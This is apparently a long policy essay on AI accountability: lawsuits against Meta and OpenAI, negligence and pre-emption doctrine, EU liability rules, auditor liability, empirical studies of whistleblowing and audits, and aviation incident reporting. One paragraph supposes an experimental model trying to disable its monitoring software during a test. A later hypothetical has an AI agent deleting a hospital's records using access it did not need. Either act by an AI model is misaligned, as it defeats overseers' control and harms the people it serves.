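Settling a lawsuit can also stop it from producing information. Meta's settlement with the states ended the California trial before Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, could testify (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The settlement came almost five years after Haugen's disclosures. The initial figure of $17 billion was about 8.5% of Meta's 2025 revenue. Meta also agreed to limit children's daily use and stop sending them notifications during school hours. Some former employees had called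 its earlier safety features window dressing.

### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

The first lawsuits over ChatGPT relied on records that users already had. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Their main evidence was Adam's saved conversations, in which they allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to harm himself. OpenAI denies that it caused his death and says he misused the product. Unlike Neurontin patients, the parents could get specific facts from the logs without a whistleblower.

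But a chat log cannot show what managers knew, so for that the Raine complaint drew on press reports and public remarks by former staff about rushed safety testing before OpenAI released its GPT-4o model in May 2024. Seven more lawsuits in November 2025 made similar allegations, including that OpenAI had squeezed months of testing into a week. Insiders therefore helped these plaintiffs through their public statements rather than through a large collection of leaked files.

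In October 2026, eight states filed separate suits against OpenAI. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be too agreeable, that the chatbot can reinforce delusions and encourage violence or self-harm, and that OpenAI misled the public about the chatbot's safety. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states also accuse the company of failing to disclose known risks. OpenAI replied that it had added parental controls and other protections for young users and would work with the states on industry-wide rules.

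*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that the coalition is much smaller than the group of 42 attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023, but that dozens of private suits are also under way. The states are using consumer protection law, as New Mexico did against Meta. Under that law, a state can often win by proving that a company misled the public, without proving that the product caused a particular death. To show that OpenAI knew its statements were false, the states would still need evidence of what its staff had found.

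Xinhua's account, which draws on the states' announcements and court filings, mentions no collection of leaked documents like Haugen's. It mostly describes how the chatbot behaves and how OpenAI presented it. If the states are right that OpenAI hid what it knew, much of the proof will probably have to come from discovery or new whistleblowers.

Saved conversations can partly replace leaks when a chatbot harms its own user, but they would not help if the danger arose inside the company. For example, if an experimental model tried to disable its monitoring software during a private test, no outsider would have a log of it, so an employee's documents would be much more valuable.

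### How courts decide what counts as careful

A company that knew of a danger may still argue that it met the standard of care by following common industry practice.

Judge Learned Hand addressed that answer in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, the tug T.J. Hooper and another tug were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Weather broadcasts had predicted the storm and other tugs had taken shelter, but neither of these two had a working radio. Hand held their owners responsible even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time. He wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new and available devices, and that courts must in the end decide what precautions the law requires.

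If no frontier developer ran some cheap and useful safety test, a court could therefore find all of them negligent. But Hand's case was unusually easy, because radios were affordable and the tugs that took shelter showed that the warnings worked. For many AI precautions, a plaintiff would need experts to testify that the precaution existed, that the company could afford it and that it would have prevented the harm. Auditors who had studied several developers would be well placed to give that testimony.

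Courts also consider published standards, such as those of engineering bodies, but treat them as evidence that either side can dispute. But in many American states, a company that breaks a safety law without an excuse is automatically negligent if the law was meant to prevent that kind of accident and protect that kind of victim. A plaintiff could argue that this rule applies when a large developer breaks its published safety framework, since SB 53 makes the breach unlawful. The developer could answer that SB 53 concerns catastrophes and was not meant to protect victims of smaller accidents.

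Without such a law, many courts treat a company's breach of its own policy as evidence, but not proof, of negligence. If a breach automatically made a company liable, companies would have another reason to promise less.

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) worry that when an AI system makes its own plans, its developers can blame its autonomy for any harm. They propose that courts examine the developers' decisions, partly by using the system's "safety architecture", or built-in safeguards, as evidence of how careful the developers were. A court that did this would need someone to explain the safeguards, which an audit could already have done.

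### How an audit can help either side

Suppose an auditor warns a developer that its filter against requests for malware fails in Portuguese. The developer does nothing, and six months later criminals use Portuguese prompts to write malware. The audit report would show when the company learned of the danger. If senior managers read the report and left the filter unfixed to save money, the report could also support punitive damages.

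A clean audit helps the defence. If the auditor had tested the filter in many languages and found no serious weakness, the company could argue that a careful developer would have relied on the result. But a court should give the audit weight only on what the auditor examined. An audit of English prompts is no evidence that a company was careful about Portuguese ones, and an auditor who relied mostly on the company's test results adds little to the company's testimony.

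Companies can try to keep bad findings out of court by having lawyers commission the audit. After a data breach in 2019, the bank Capital One had its lawyers hire the security firm Mandiant to investigate. Customers sued, and in 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to hand over Mandiant's report, because the bank would have commissioned much the same investigation without a lawsuit.

Facebook had more success with a lawyer-led investigation of the apps on its platform, which it began after a scandal in which the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on millions of users. A Massachusetts trial court ordered Facebook to share much of what it had found. NACDL's *Attorney General Maura Healey v. Facebook, Inc*, a brief from an association of defence lawyers, argued that the order violated legal protections. In 2021, the state's highest court protected the lawyers' opinions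 and private communications but not the underlying facts.

A company can also be liable for misdescribing an outside review. In New Mexico's privacy case, the jury found that Meta had wilfully lied 26 times, including about Facebook's outside investigation of app developers, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. An AI developer that exaggerates what an auditor examined could face similar claims.

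### When compliance replaces liability

So far, audits and standards have served as evidence in lawsuits. Governments can also protect a company from lawsuits if it has passed an inspection or followed a standard. Two Supreme Court cases show that this protection depends heavily on how lawmakers write the rules.

*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's artery during heart surgery. The FDA had approved the catheter through its most demanding process, which took an average of 1,200 hours per device. A 1976 law bars states from imposing requirements on medical devices that differ from or add to the federal ones. The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that a negligence verdict would amount to such a requirement, so Riegel could not claim that Medtronic should have made a safer device than the one the FDA had approved.

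*Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) concerned Diana Levine, who lost part of an arm after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug in a dangerous way. The FDA had approved the drug's label, which mentioned the danger, but a Vermont jury decided that the warning should have been stronger, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict 6–3. Congress had never barred states from setting their own requirements for prescription drugs, and the manufacturer could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA. The majority added that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, that manufacturers knew more about their own products, and that lawsuits could uncover dangers the agency had missed.

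If Congress ever licenses AI models, it will face the same choice. Under a law like the one for devices, licensing would replace much of liability, so a mistake by the regulator would also deprive victims of compensation. A law like the one for drugs would keep lawsuits as a check on the regulator, but a developer could pass every federal test and still lose in court.

Approval does not protect a device maker that breaks the FDA's rules, since states may let victims sue over breaches of state duties that match federal requirements. But in *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that victims cannot sue a company under state law for deceiving the FDA, and left policing that deception to the agency. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer that won approval with rigged tests might face no lawsuit over the deception unless the regulator discovered it, which would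 make whistleblowers more important.

Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defence against certain data-breach claims if their security programmes reasonably follow a recognised framework. Early versions of California's SB 813 would have gone further by making it harder to sue a developer for injury or property damage if a state-approved outside body had certified its model.

The effect of certification on a lawsuit depends on how strongly it protects the developer. Immunity would end a victim's case however careless the developer had been, even if a leaked memo showed that managers had hidden a failed test. A presumption that a certified developer took reasonable care would be weaker, because the victim could rebut it with evidence such as that memo. Under a presumption, whistleblowing would therefore limit the damage from a bad audit.

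Supporters of such protection argue that it gives developers a reason to accept audits and some certainty about what the law expects. However, the economic models suggest that companies that can escape liability by meeting a minimum standard have little reason to exceed it. The argument for protection therefore depends on how rigorous the certification is. California has not yet published its criteria for certifying verifiers, so nobody can tell how demanding they will be.

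### Europe's new rules of evidence

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier for victims to use company records, and compliance does not give a company general immunity. Each member state must pass laws to implement the directive, which will apply to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI systems, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Liability is strict, but victims must show that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them.

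Suppose a medical chatbot tells a woman to stop taking a necessary drug, and she ends up in hospital. If she sues and presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with safeguards for trade secrets. That could include test results, an audit report or a report of an earlier incident. She would not need a whistleblower first, although a leak could help make her claim plausible.

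The court must then presume that the chatbot was defective in any of three situations:

- The company refuses to disclose the evidence.
- The chatbot breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- The chatbot obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

Even if the company hands over everything, the technology may be so complex that the woman finds it excessively difficult to prove her case. If she can show that a defect is likely, the court must presume that there was one. It can similarly presume that the defect caused the harm. The company can try to disprove any of these presumptions.

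These rules address a problem in American discovery, where a plaintiff can obtain thousands of documents and still be unable to explain why a model behaved as it did. They also make secrecy riskier, since a company that withholds its records may lose the case for doing so. But a refusal to disclose helps the plaintiff only if the court knows that relevant evidence exists, and a company that never ran a test has no results to hand over.

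A company can still avoid liability by showing that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the member state has removed this defence. Incident reporting could weaken the defence, because a company could hardly argue that a defect was undiscoverable if other developers had already published reports of similar failures.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but not property or data used only for work. Only individuals can claim under it, so a company whose servers were attacked by an AI agent would have to sue under another law. The European Commission proposed separate rules to make other claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew them in 2025.

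### When the auditor is wrong

Someone harmed by a failed audit may want to sue the auditor, especially if the audited company has gone bankrupt. American courts have long limited such claims when the loss is only financial. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants approved the books of an insolvent company, and a lender that relied on the audit lost money. Judge Benjamin Cardozo refused to let the lender sue for ordinary negligence, because a single mistake could then expose accountants to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". They could still be liable for fraud.

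Auditors face a greater risk of liability when people suffer physical harm. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California court allowed a woman who had slipped in new shoes to sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, because the magazine had given the shoes its seal of approval. If courts treated AI certificates the same way, someone injured after relying on one might be able to sue the auditor.

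But an auditor's duty may be narrower than the public expects. The German firm TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company that was filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. In 2017, the EU's highest court ruled that such inspectors had no general duty to test the implants or make surprise visits, but had to act on evidence that something was wrong. A Paris appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent. If AI auditors had a similar duty, an employee's tip could oblige them to look further, and they could be liable for ignoring it.

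Unlimited liability could drive careful auditors out of the field. Suppose an audit earns a $2 million fee and has a 1% chance of missing a flaw that causes $1 billion in damage. If the auditor had to pay for all the damage, the expected cost would be $10 million, five times the fee. Most auditors would refuse the work or limit it to questions that hardly matter. A cap of $50 million would reduce the expected cost to $500,000, but it would leave victims with less and give the auditor less reason to be thorough.

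Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours that protect auditors and safety researchers who act in good faith and follow established best practices, without leaving a gap in liability. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", a body with government-approved standards and the power to revoke a careless auditor's accreditation. An auditor could then lose its business over a bad audit even if a liability cap protected it from most of the damages. The body would need a way to find bad audits before they caused harm, such as tips from the auditor's own staff.

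## Studies of audits and whistleblowing combined with enforcement

Cases such as Neurontin show that an insider's evidence can make a lawsuit succeed, but not how often this happens or how much the insider adds. To find out, economists and accounting researchers have compared hundreds or thousands of cases. They have studied corporate fraud, fraud against the American government and industrial pollution, but not AI. A regulator or court could already punish offenders in all these areas, so the researchers could study what whistleblowers or better audits add to enforcement, but not what they would achieve without it.

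### Who exposes corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales traced how the public first learned of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits, because law firms sue almost automatically when bad news makes a share price fall. They left out companies with less than $750 million in assets, cases that judges dismissed and settlements below $3 million. For each remaining case, they read about 800 news articles to work out who had started the revelations.

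The company's own managers or board revealed 64 of the frauds. Of the other 152, employees exposed 17%, short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) 14.5%, journalists 13%, industry regulators such as the FDA 13%, auditors 10.5% and the SEC 7%.

Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the False Claims Act often gives whistleblowers part of the money recovered, compared with 14% in other industries. Frivolous lawsuits were no more common in health care, so the rewards do not seem to have attracted many false claims.

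Auditors, by contrast, had an incentive not to expose fraud. Half of those who exposed one soon lost the client, compared with about 15% when someone else exposed it, and they did not win significantly more new clients to make up for the loss. Only about 16 auditors in the sample exposed a fraud, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the result supports the common complaint that auditors suffer for giving bad news to the companies that pay them.

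Dyck and colleagues also compared cases from before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the energy company Enron collapsed. The auditors' share of exposed frauds rose from 6% to 24% and the SEC's from 5% to 10%, while the employees' share fell from 18% to 13%. The employees' share could have fallen only because others exposed more fraud, so the fall doesn't show that the Act's new protection for employees failed. Suppose that employees expose 18 of 100 frauds and auditors expose 6. If auditors start to expose 30 and nobody else changes, the total rises to 124 and the employees' share falls to 14.5%.

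Dyck and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot tell which change made auditors more active. At about the same time, Congress banned audit firms from selling consulting services to the companies they audited, gave independent directors the power to hire and fire auditors, and required checks of companies' internal controls. Auditors faced a greater risk of lawsuits too.

They conclude that the United States relies on a "complex web of market actors that complement each other". They use "complement" in the looser sense, since their data show only that different people expose different frauds.

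### The claim that tips expose more fraud than audits

Ganz and Koch argue for AI whistleblower laws by saying that in other industries, whistleblower protections surface 40% of fraud and internal audits only 16.5%. They cite a 2018 law review article by Sonia Katyal, *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. The figures appear to come originally from a 2016 survey in which members of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners described frauds they had investigated. Tips had exposed 39.1% of those cases and internal audits 16.5%.

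If that is the source, the figures provide little evidence about whistleblower laws. The survey mostly covered people who stole from or cheated their own employers. A company usually wants to catch such people, whereas an AI company that misreported its safety tests would have a reason to hide it. Only about half the tips came from employees, and the rest came from customers, suppliers and others.

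Even perfect figures of this kind could not rank the levers, because they leave out the frauds that each lever prevents. Suppose 100 companies would commit fraud if nobody audited them, and audits deter 80 of them. Of the 20 frauds that go ahead, tips expose eight, audits three and journalists nine. Tips would then account for 40% of detected cases and audits for only 15%, although audits had prevented ten times as many frauds as tips exposed.

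Such figures also attribute each case to whoever reported it first. If an employee reports a fraud a week before the auditors would have found it, the case counts as detected by a tip, even though the tip shortened the fraud by only a week.

The figures also leave out frauds that nobody detects. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023), Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated how many there are by studying the clients of Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest audit firms until it collapsed over its role as Enron's auditor. Its clients then had to find new auditors, and journalists, short sellers and the companies' own boards began looking for other scandals. The researchers compared 353 of these clients with 2,404 other large companies, counting only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003.

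They assumed that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all their frauds. The share of frauds that ordinary scrutiny catches is then

rate of exposed fraud at other companies ÷ rate of exposed fraud at Andersen's former clients.

For example, if investigators exposed fraud at 3% of Andersen's former clients and 1% of other companies, ordinary scrutiny would catch one fraud in three. The researchers' best estimate is similar, at 33% (95% confidence interval 24 to 45%). This estimate combines 21 frauds that auditors exposed with 168 corrections to published accounts, not all of which involved fraud. When the researchers used shareholder lawsuits or SEC enforcement instead, the estimates were 47% and 52%.

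The evidence supports the surprising assumption that Andersen's clients were typical. On eight measures, they had looked no more fraudulent than other companies before the scandal. The researchers also found no significant difference between the two groups in 2004–2006, after the special attention had faded. The assumption that scrutiny exposed every fraud is probably false, but correcting it would make the estimated share of frauds that ordinary scrutiny catches even smaller.

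If only a third of frauds come to light, a method that exposes 40% of the detected cases catches about 13% of all frauds. Nobody knows whether the hidden cases are ones that employees rarely see or ones that auditors rarely check. The Andersen study leaves this unresolved because new auditors, journalists and investors all increased their scrutiny at once.

### What whistleblowers add to an investigation

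In *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, Call, Martin and colleagues (2018) studied what happens when investigators have a whistleblower's help, using cases that the SEC and the Justice Department had brought over false financial reports since 2002. They identified whistleblowers mainly from 934 employee complaints to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which handles claims of retaliation under Sarbanes-Oxley. According to CFO, a magazine for finance executives, the sample contained 658 enforcement actions, 148 of which involved a whistleblower.

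Companies in those 148 cases were 8.5% more likely to face a financial penalty, and their employees were 6.6% more likely to face criminal sanctions. The penalties were also larger, as ASU News' *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017) reports:

| Predicted outcome | Without a whistleblower | With a whistleblower |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for the company | $8.7 million | $30.5 million |
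| Penalties for employees | $22.8 million | $69.4 million |
| Prison sentence | 22.5 months | 41.9 months |

Regulators also began proceedings sooner when there was a whistleblower. Yet in 135 of the 148 cases, the employee complained after an investigation had started. This suggests that insiders are often most useful for explaining what happened once an investigation is under way. However, the complaint dates may be misleading, because employees usually complain to OSHA after suffering retaliation, and some may have alerted the SEC earlier.

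News reports of this research give inconsistent figures because some describe a draft. Compliance Week reported that whistleblowers increased penalties by 30%, and JD Supra reported more than $16 billion in extra penalties and a delay of ten months. The draft covered 1,133 enforcement actions from 1978 to 2012. In their summary of the draft, Call and colleagues estimated that a whistleblower added about $77 million to a company's penalty, but the predicted difference in the final version is about $22 million. They also emphasised in the draft that cases with whistleblowers took longer overall, and in the final version that regulators started proceedings sooner. These findings can both be true because a case can start early and still take a long time.

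A few very large penalties can distort averages like these, and Call and colleagues advise caution. Kuvvet (2019), in *Are a few huge outcomes distorting financial misconduct research?*, argued that 11 of the 1,133 enforcement actions in the larger sample produced the result. Kuvvet also objected that it was unclear how the researchers had decided which cases involved a whistleblower. Call and colleagues rejected both criticisms in *A Response to “Are a Few Huge Outcomes Distorting Financial Misconduct Research?”*, writing that their evidence did not depend solely on extreme cases.

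Whistleblowers may be more likely to come forward in the worst cases, which would bring heavy penalties anyway, and this explanation is harder to rule out. Kuvvet compares it to medical emergencies, where the most serious ones lead to both more emergency calls and more treatment. Call and colleagues adjusted for many signs of seriousness, such as how long the misconduct lasted and how many senior executives took part, but regulators and employees may know things about a case that do not appear in the data. They also could not see whether the SEC used a particular employee's information.

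Even if whistleblowers caused the larger penalties, this would not show that whistleblowing and enforcement are complements in reducing harm. If the benefit is measured in penalties paid, the two are complements almost by definition, since nobody pays a penalty without enforcement. The public cares more about whether the prospect of larger penalties prevents misconduct, but Call and colleagues studied only companies that had already faced enforcement.

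Enforcement may also encourage whistleblowing. *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) explains that many employees have never heard of whistleblower programmes or doubt that regulators will investigate their tips. This is one reason regulators increasingly publicise cases in which a whistleblower helped them.

### Whether rewards bring better tips and less fraud

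*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) examines more than 5,000 lawsuits under the False Claims Act from 1994 to 2012. During those years, three appeals-court decisions increased what whistleblowers could expect to gain, for example by raising the penalties they could share in. The study used these decisions to look for a change in whistleblowing that was unrelated to how serious the misconduct was. Each decision applied only to courts in one region, so the researchers could compare those courts with courts elsewhere before and after the change.

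Courts where rewards rose received 6.9% more lawsuits. The Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating each one, joined 3.2% more of them and saw 3% more end in settlement. These results fit better with higher rewards bringing in useful information than with officials being overwhelmed. Overwhelmed officials might also have taken longer, but they would probably have joined a smaller share of the cases. Employees were also no less likely to raise the problem inside the company first, contrary to what critics of rewards had feared.

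In the published study, lawsuits settled slightly more often where the rewards were higher, so the settlement rate does not show that money attracts meritless claims. In an earlier draft, Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) had worried about such claims because only 30% of the lawsuits settled, but a low rate would show that money attracts them only if larger rewards went with a lower rate.

Dey and colleagues also tracked as many as 1,168 of the whistleblowers. More than a third said they lost their jobs, and only 21% reported no retaliation. Over the long term, their incomes were about 8.6%, or $6,500 a year, lower than those of similar colleagues. That estimate is rough, because the researchers used the median income of each person's neighbourhood instead of their actual pay. The average whistleblower could expect a reward of about $140,000, which the researchers equate with about three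 years' pay for an ordinary employee.

Ganz and Koch cite self-reported pay from engineers at Anthropic, for whom $140,000 would be about three months' pay. A reward that makes up for a typical American worker's losses might therefore do little to persuade an AI researcher with valuable shares to blow the whistle.

Rewards might also deter misconduct, but this deterrence is hard to measure because extra tips can increase the number of detected frauds even as the true number falls. The SEC's reward programme, which Congress created in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, is also hard to study because, as Berger and Lee explain, it applied to almost all public companies at once, leaving no obvious comparison group.

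In *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022), Berger and Lee used state law to find a comparison group. Some states already paid whistleblowers who exposed accounting fraud at companies in which the state's pension fund had invested, so these companies faced a risk of paid whistleblowing before the federal programme began. If rewards deter fraud, the federal programme should have made more difference at companies that the state laws did not reach. According to Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?*, Berger and Lee concluded that the federal programme did deter fraud, and that such programmes are effective in "motivating managers to prevent and avoid fraud".

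In earlier doctoral research, Lee estimated that exposure to the state laws reduced the probability of accounting fraud by 7%. Wiedman and Zhu (2023), in *The deterrent effect of the SEC Whistleblower Program*, also found significantly less fraud in financial reports after the federal programme began. The main weakness of Berger and Lee's comparison is that pension funds do not choose investments at random. The companies they avoid may differ in other ways, and so might have responded differently to the financial crisis or to other parts of Dodd-Frank.

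Lee's thesis also comes close to testing whether state and federal rewards are substitutes. After the federal programme began, fraud fell more at companies without earlier exposure to state rewards. Federal rewards therefore seem to have helped less where state rewards were already in place. But both policies reward the same people for much the same information, so we cannot infer from this result how rewards would interact with audits.

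Rewards may also direct attention towards misconduct that regulators already know how to find. ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, raised this concern after an analysis of more than 5,000 SEC enforcement documents from 2011 to 2025. Similarly, an AI regulator might reward evidence of missed reporting deadlines but neglect tips about unfamiliar dangers.

### Changing who pays the auditor

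The best evidence on audits comes from a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that this system was largely corrupt, with auditors typically reporting emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it.

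The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group continued to choose and pay its own auditors. For the other, the researchers changed several things together:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

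Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. Because factories were randomly assigned to the new system, this is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than the studies of fraud provide.

But the researchers cannot tell which of the changes mattered. Repeat measurements might have been enough by themselves, because auditors would fear getting caught. Or they might have achieved little as long as factories could still replace an honest auditor with a more obliging one. A government that copied only the random assignment could get most of the benefit or none of it. To separate the effects, the researchers would have needed more groups of factories, including some with only one of the changes.

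The experiment also kept enforcement the same for both groups. Factories probably cut their pollution because the regulator could punish them once it had honest reports. If so, honest audits would achieve much less without a regulator, and audits and enforcement would be complements. Testing this would also have required comparing old and new audits under a much weaker or stronger regulator.

Audits in Gujarat were easier to check than many AI audits are, because a technician can measure a chimney's emissions again and compare the result with a legal limit. An AI auditor can repeat a standard test of a model, but there is no agreed way to measure whether the company has looked hard enough for unknown dangers. Random assignment and central payment could make AI auditors more honest, but the auditors would still have to work out what to look for.

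### How to test two levers together

To test whether audits and whistleblower channels are complements, researchers would ideally assign companies at random to four groups: one with neither, one with audits, one with a channel and one with both. All four groups would face the same penalties. Suppose that the following shares of companies then commit a serious safety violation in a year:

| | No channel | Channel |
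|---|---|---|
| **No audits** | 40% | 32% |
| **Audits** | 30% | 15% |

Without a channel, audits reduce the rate by 10 percentage points, from 40% to 30%. With a channel, they reduce it by 17 points, from 32% to 15%. The difference is

(32 − 15) − (40 − 30) = 7 points.

A positive difference means the levers are complements. If the group with both had a rate of 25%, the difference would be minus 3, and they would be substitutes.

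The researchers would need to measure violations the same way in every group, for example by sending independent testers to a random sample of companies. If they counted only the violations that audits and tips uncovered, the companies with both audits and whistleblowing might look the most dangerous because a larger share of their violations would be found.

Hardly any study has this design. Most researchers change or compare one lever while the others stay the same, as Dey and colleagues did with rewards. Others study several changes made at the same time, as in Gujarat or after Sarbanes-Oxley. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel come closer. They study whether companies are more likely to keep their promises to police themselves when the government inspects them heavily. But companies choose whether to make that promise, so those that do may differ in other ways from those that don't.

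One obstacle is that there are only a handful of frontier AI developers. Researchers would need about 1,270 companies in each of four groups, or roughly 5,100 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the 7-point difference at the usual 5% level of statistical significance. A trial that tested every combination of incident reporting, whistleblowing, liability and audits would need 16 groups.

A trial might be possible among the hospitals, employers and other organisations that use AI systems, which far outnumber the companies that build the most capable models. Governments could also introduce audits and whistleblower protections at different times in different places, so that some organisations had only one of them for a while. The results might not apply to the companies that build the models, which have more technical secrets and could cause much greater harm.

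## Evidence on whether fear of liability suppresses incident reports

Liability and incident reporting seem to be the two measures most likely to work against each other. A company that reports an incident creates evidence that a plaintiff or regulator may use against it. The more it could lose in court, the more reason it has to report less, or to report vaguely. Suppose a developer's AI agent deletes a hospital's records. An engineer might write that the agent had permissions it didn't need and that the team had known this for months. That would help other developers avoid the mistake, but it would also help the hospital sue, so the company's lawyers might prefer a vaguer description, such as "an unexpected configuration issue".

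*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on interviews with more than 60 people who deal with data breaches. It found that after cyberattacks, lawyers often tell outside investigators not to write a formal report, or to leave out advice on improving security, in case plaintiffs obtain it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews nine American industries and lists fear of liability among the top reasons people and companies give for not reporting. But these reasons don't show how many more reports would arrive with legal protection. The closest thing to a test comes from aviation, where that protection has changed several times.

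### How aviation protects people who report

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early through cloud and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided a crash at the same place. United warned its own pilots but, according to NASA's *ASRS*, had no way to share the warning with other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting programme in 1975, but pilots didn't trust an agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the FAA handed the programme to NASA, which studies aviation but doesn't regulate it. NASA still runs it as the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

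Suppose a pilot accidentally flies at the wrong altitude and reports it. NASA returns the part of the form with the pilot's name as a receipt, keeps no copy, and removes identifying details from the rest. The FAA cannot use the report to punish the pilot. It may still learn about the mistake in another way, such as from an air traffic controller, and record a violation. But under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if:

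- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
- the pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

NASA forwards reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the reporter's name attached. The Aviation Safety Reporting System therefore protects only people who report near misses and small mistakes. It protects them from FAA penalties, but not from lawsuits.

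Separate rules apply after an accident, when the National Transportation Safety Board investigates and publishes its view of the probable cause. The U.S. Code bars plaintiffs and defendants from using any part of the Board's report in a suit for damages, but eCFR's *§ 835.2 Definitions* allows them to use the investigators' factual reports. A victim's family can therefore rely on what investigators found in the wreckage but must prove the cause itself. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes how a judge in Washington State excluded a Board report even though one side argued that factual information from an investigation was admissible.

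### What the number of aviation reports proves

*The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) contains the most direct evidence that immunity affects reporting. It describes an earlier FAA programme for reporting near misses between aircraft, which ran from 1968 to 1971. The FAA withdrew immunity after about a year, the number of reports fell dramatically, and the FAA abandoned the programme. However, this account comes from congressional testimony by aviation groups that wanted to keep immunity in the later system, and the paper gives no figures for the fall.

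The number of incident reports from pilots rose about tenfold when NASA took over the FAA's reporting program in 1976. Much of the increase was probably due to pilots trusting NASA more than the FAA. Supporters credited immunity, but the FAA had already offered to waive penalties in 1975.

At first, one timely report gave immunity to everyone involved in an incident, including people who had not reported it. The head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, tried to end this immunity in 1979, arguing that it had stopped enforcement from deterring violations. In 1976 and 1977, the FAA completed 324 cases against airline pilots, while immunity blocked another 116. One airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file a report whenever they might have broken a rule. Bond's critics replied that the FAA had lost about 28% of the blocked cases because it failed to check with NASA within 45 days.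 Under the compromise that followed, only the person who reported kept immunity, and the FAA could record a violation even when it imposed no penalty.

Reporting grew under this narrower protection. ASRS received just over 5,000 reports a year in the late 1970s and almost 8,000 a month by 2017, according to NASA. The growth suggests that many people will report their mistakes to a body they trust, even with limited immunity. But we can't tell from these figures how much of the growth immunity caused, because air traffic also increased and online forms made reporting easier. The narrower protection may also have added duplicate reports, since each crew member now had to file separately to be protected.

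The totals don't measure how safe flying is either. NASA warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of incidents, and the FAA's *Business Rules* notes that fewer than 20% of the reports enter the database. A rise in reports could mean that flying has become more dangerous, that pilots are being more honest, or that more of them are reporting to protect themselves.

Confidentiality is not always enough to get companies to take part. NASA also runs a copy of the system for American railways, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and that some later left because they thought it ineffective.

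### Hospitals that admit mistakes

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 gives American hospitals a legal privilege closer to what an AI company might want. Hospitals can send reports to approved patient safety organisations, and plaintiffs generally cannot obtain those reports or use them in court. Patients can still get their own medical records. The privilege may not cover a report that another law requires. In 2017, Florida's Supreme Court ruled that patients could obtain incident reports that state law obliged hospitals to keep. A similar privilege for AI companies might not cover compulsory reports unless lawmakers explicitly included them.

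In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if plaintiffs could not obtain the reports. But a 2012 report by the US health department's inspector general suggests that fear of lawsuits is not the main reason incidents go unreported. It examined events that harmed Medicare patients (mostly people over 65) and found that staff had not reported 86% of the events. In 62% of all events, staff had not thought that what happened was reportable. Immunity from lawsuits would not have led them to report those events, but clearer definitions of what to report might have.

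Some hospitals have tried admitting mistakes openly instead of protecting reports. From 2001, the University of Michigan's health system began investigating injuries, telling patients what had gone wrong, and offering compensation when its care was at fault. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) compared claims before and after the change, using data from 1995 to 2007:

| Average | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
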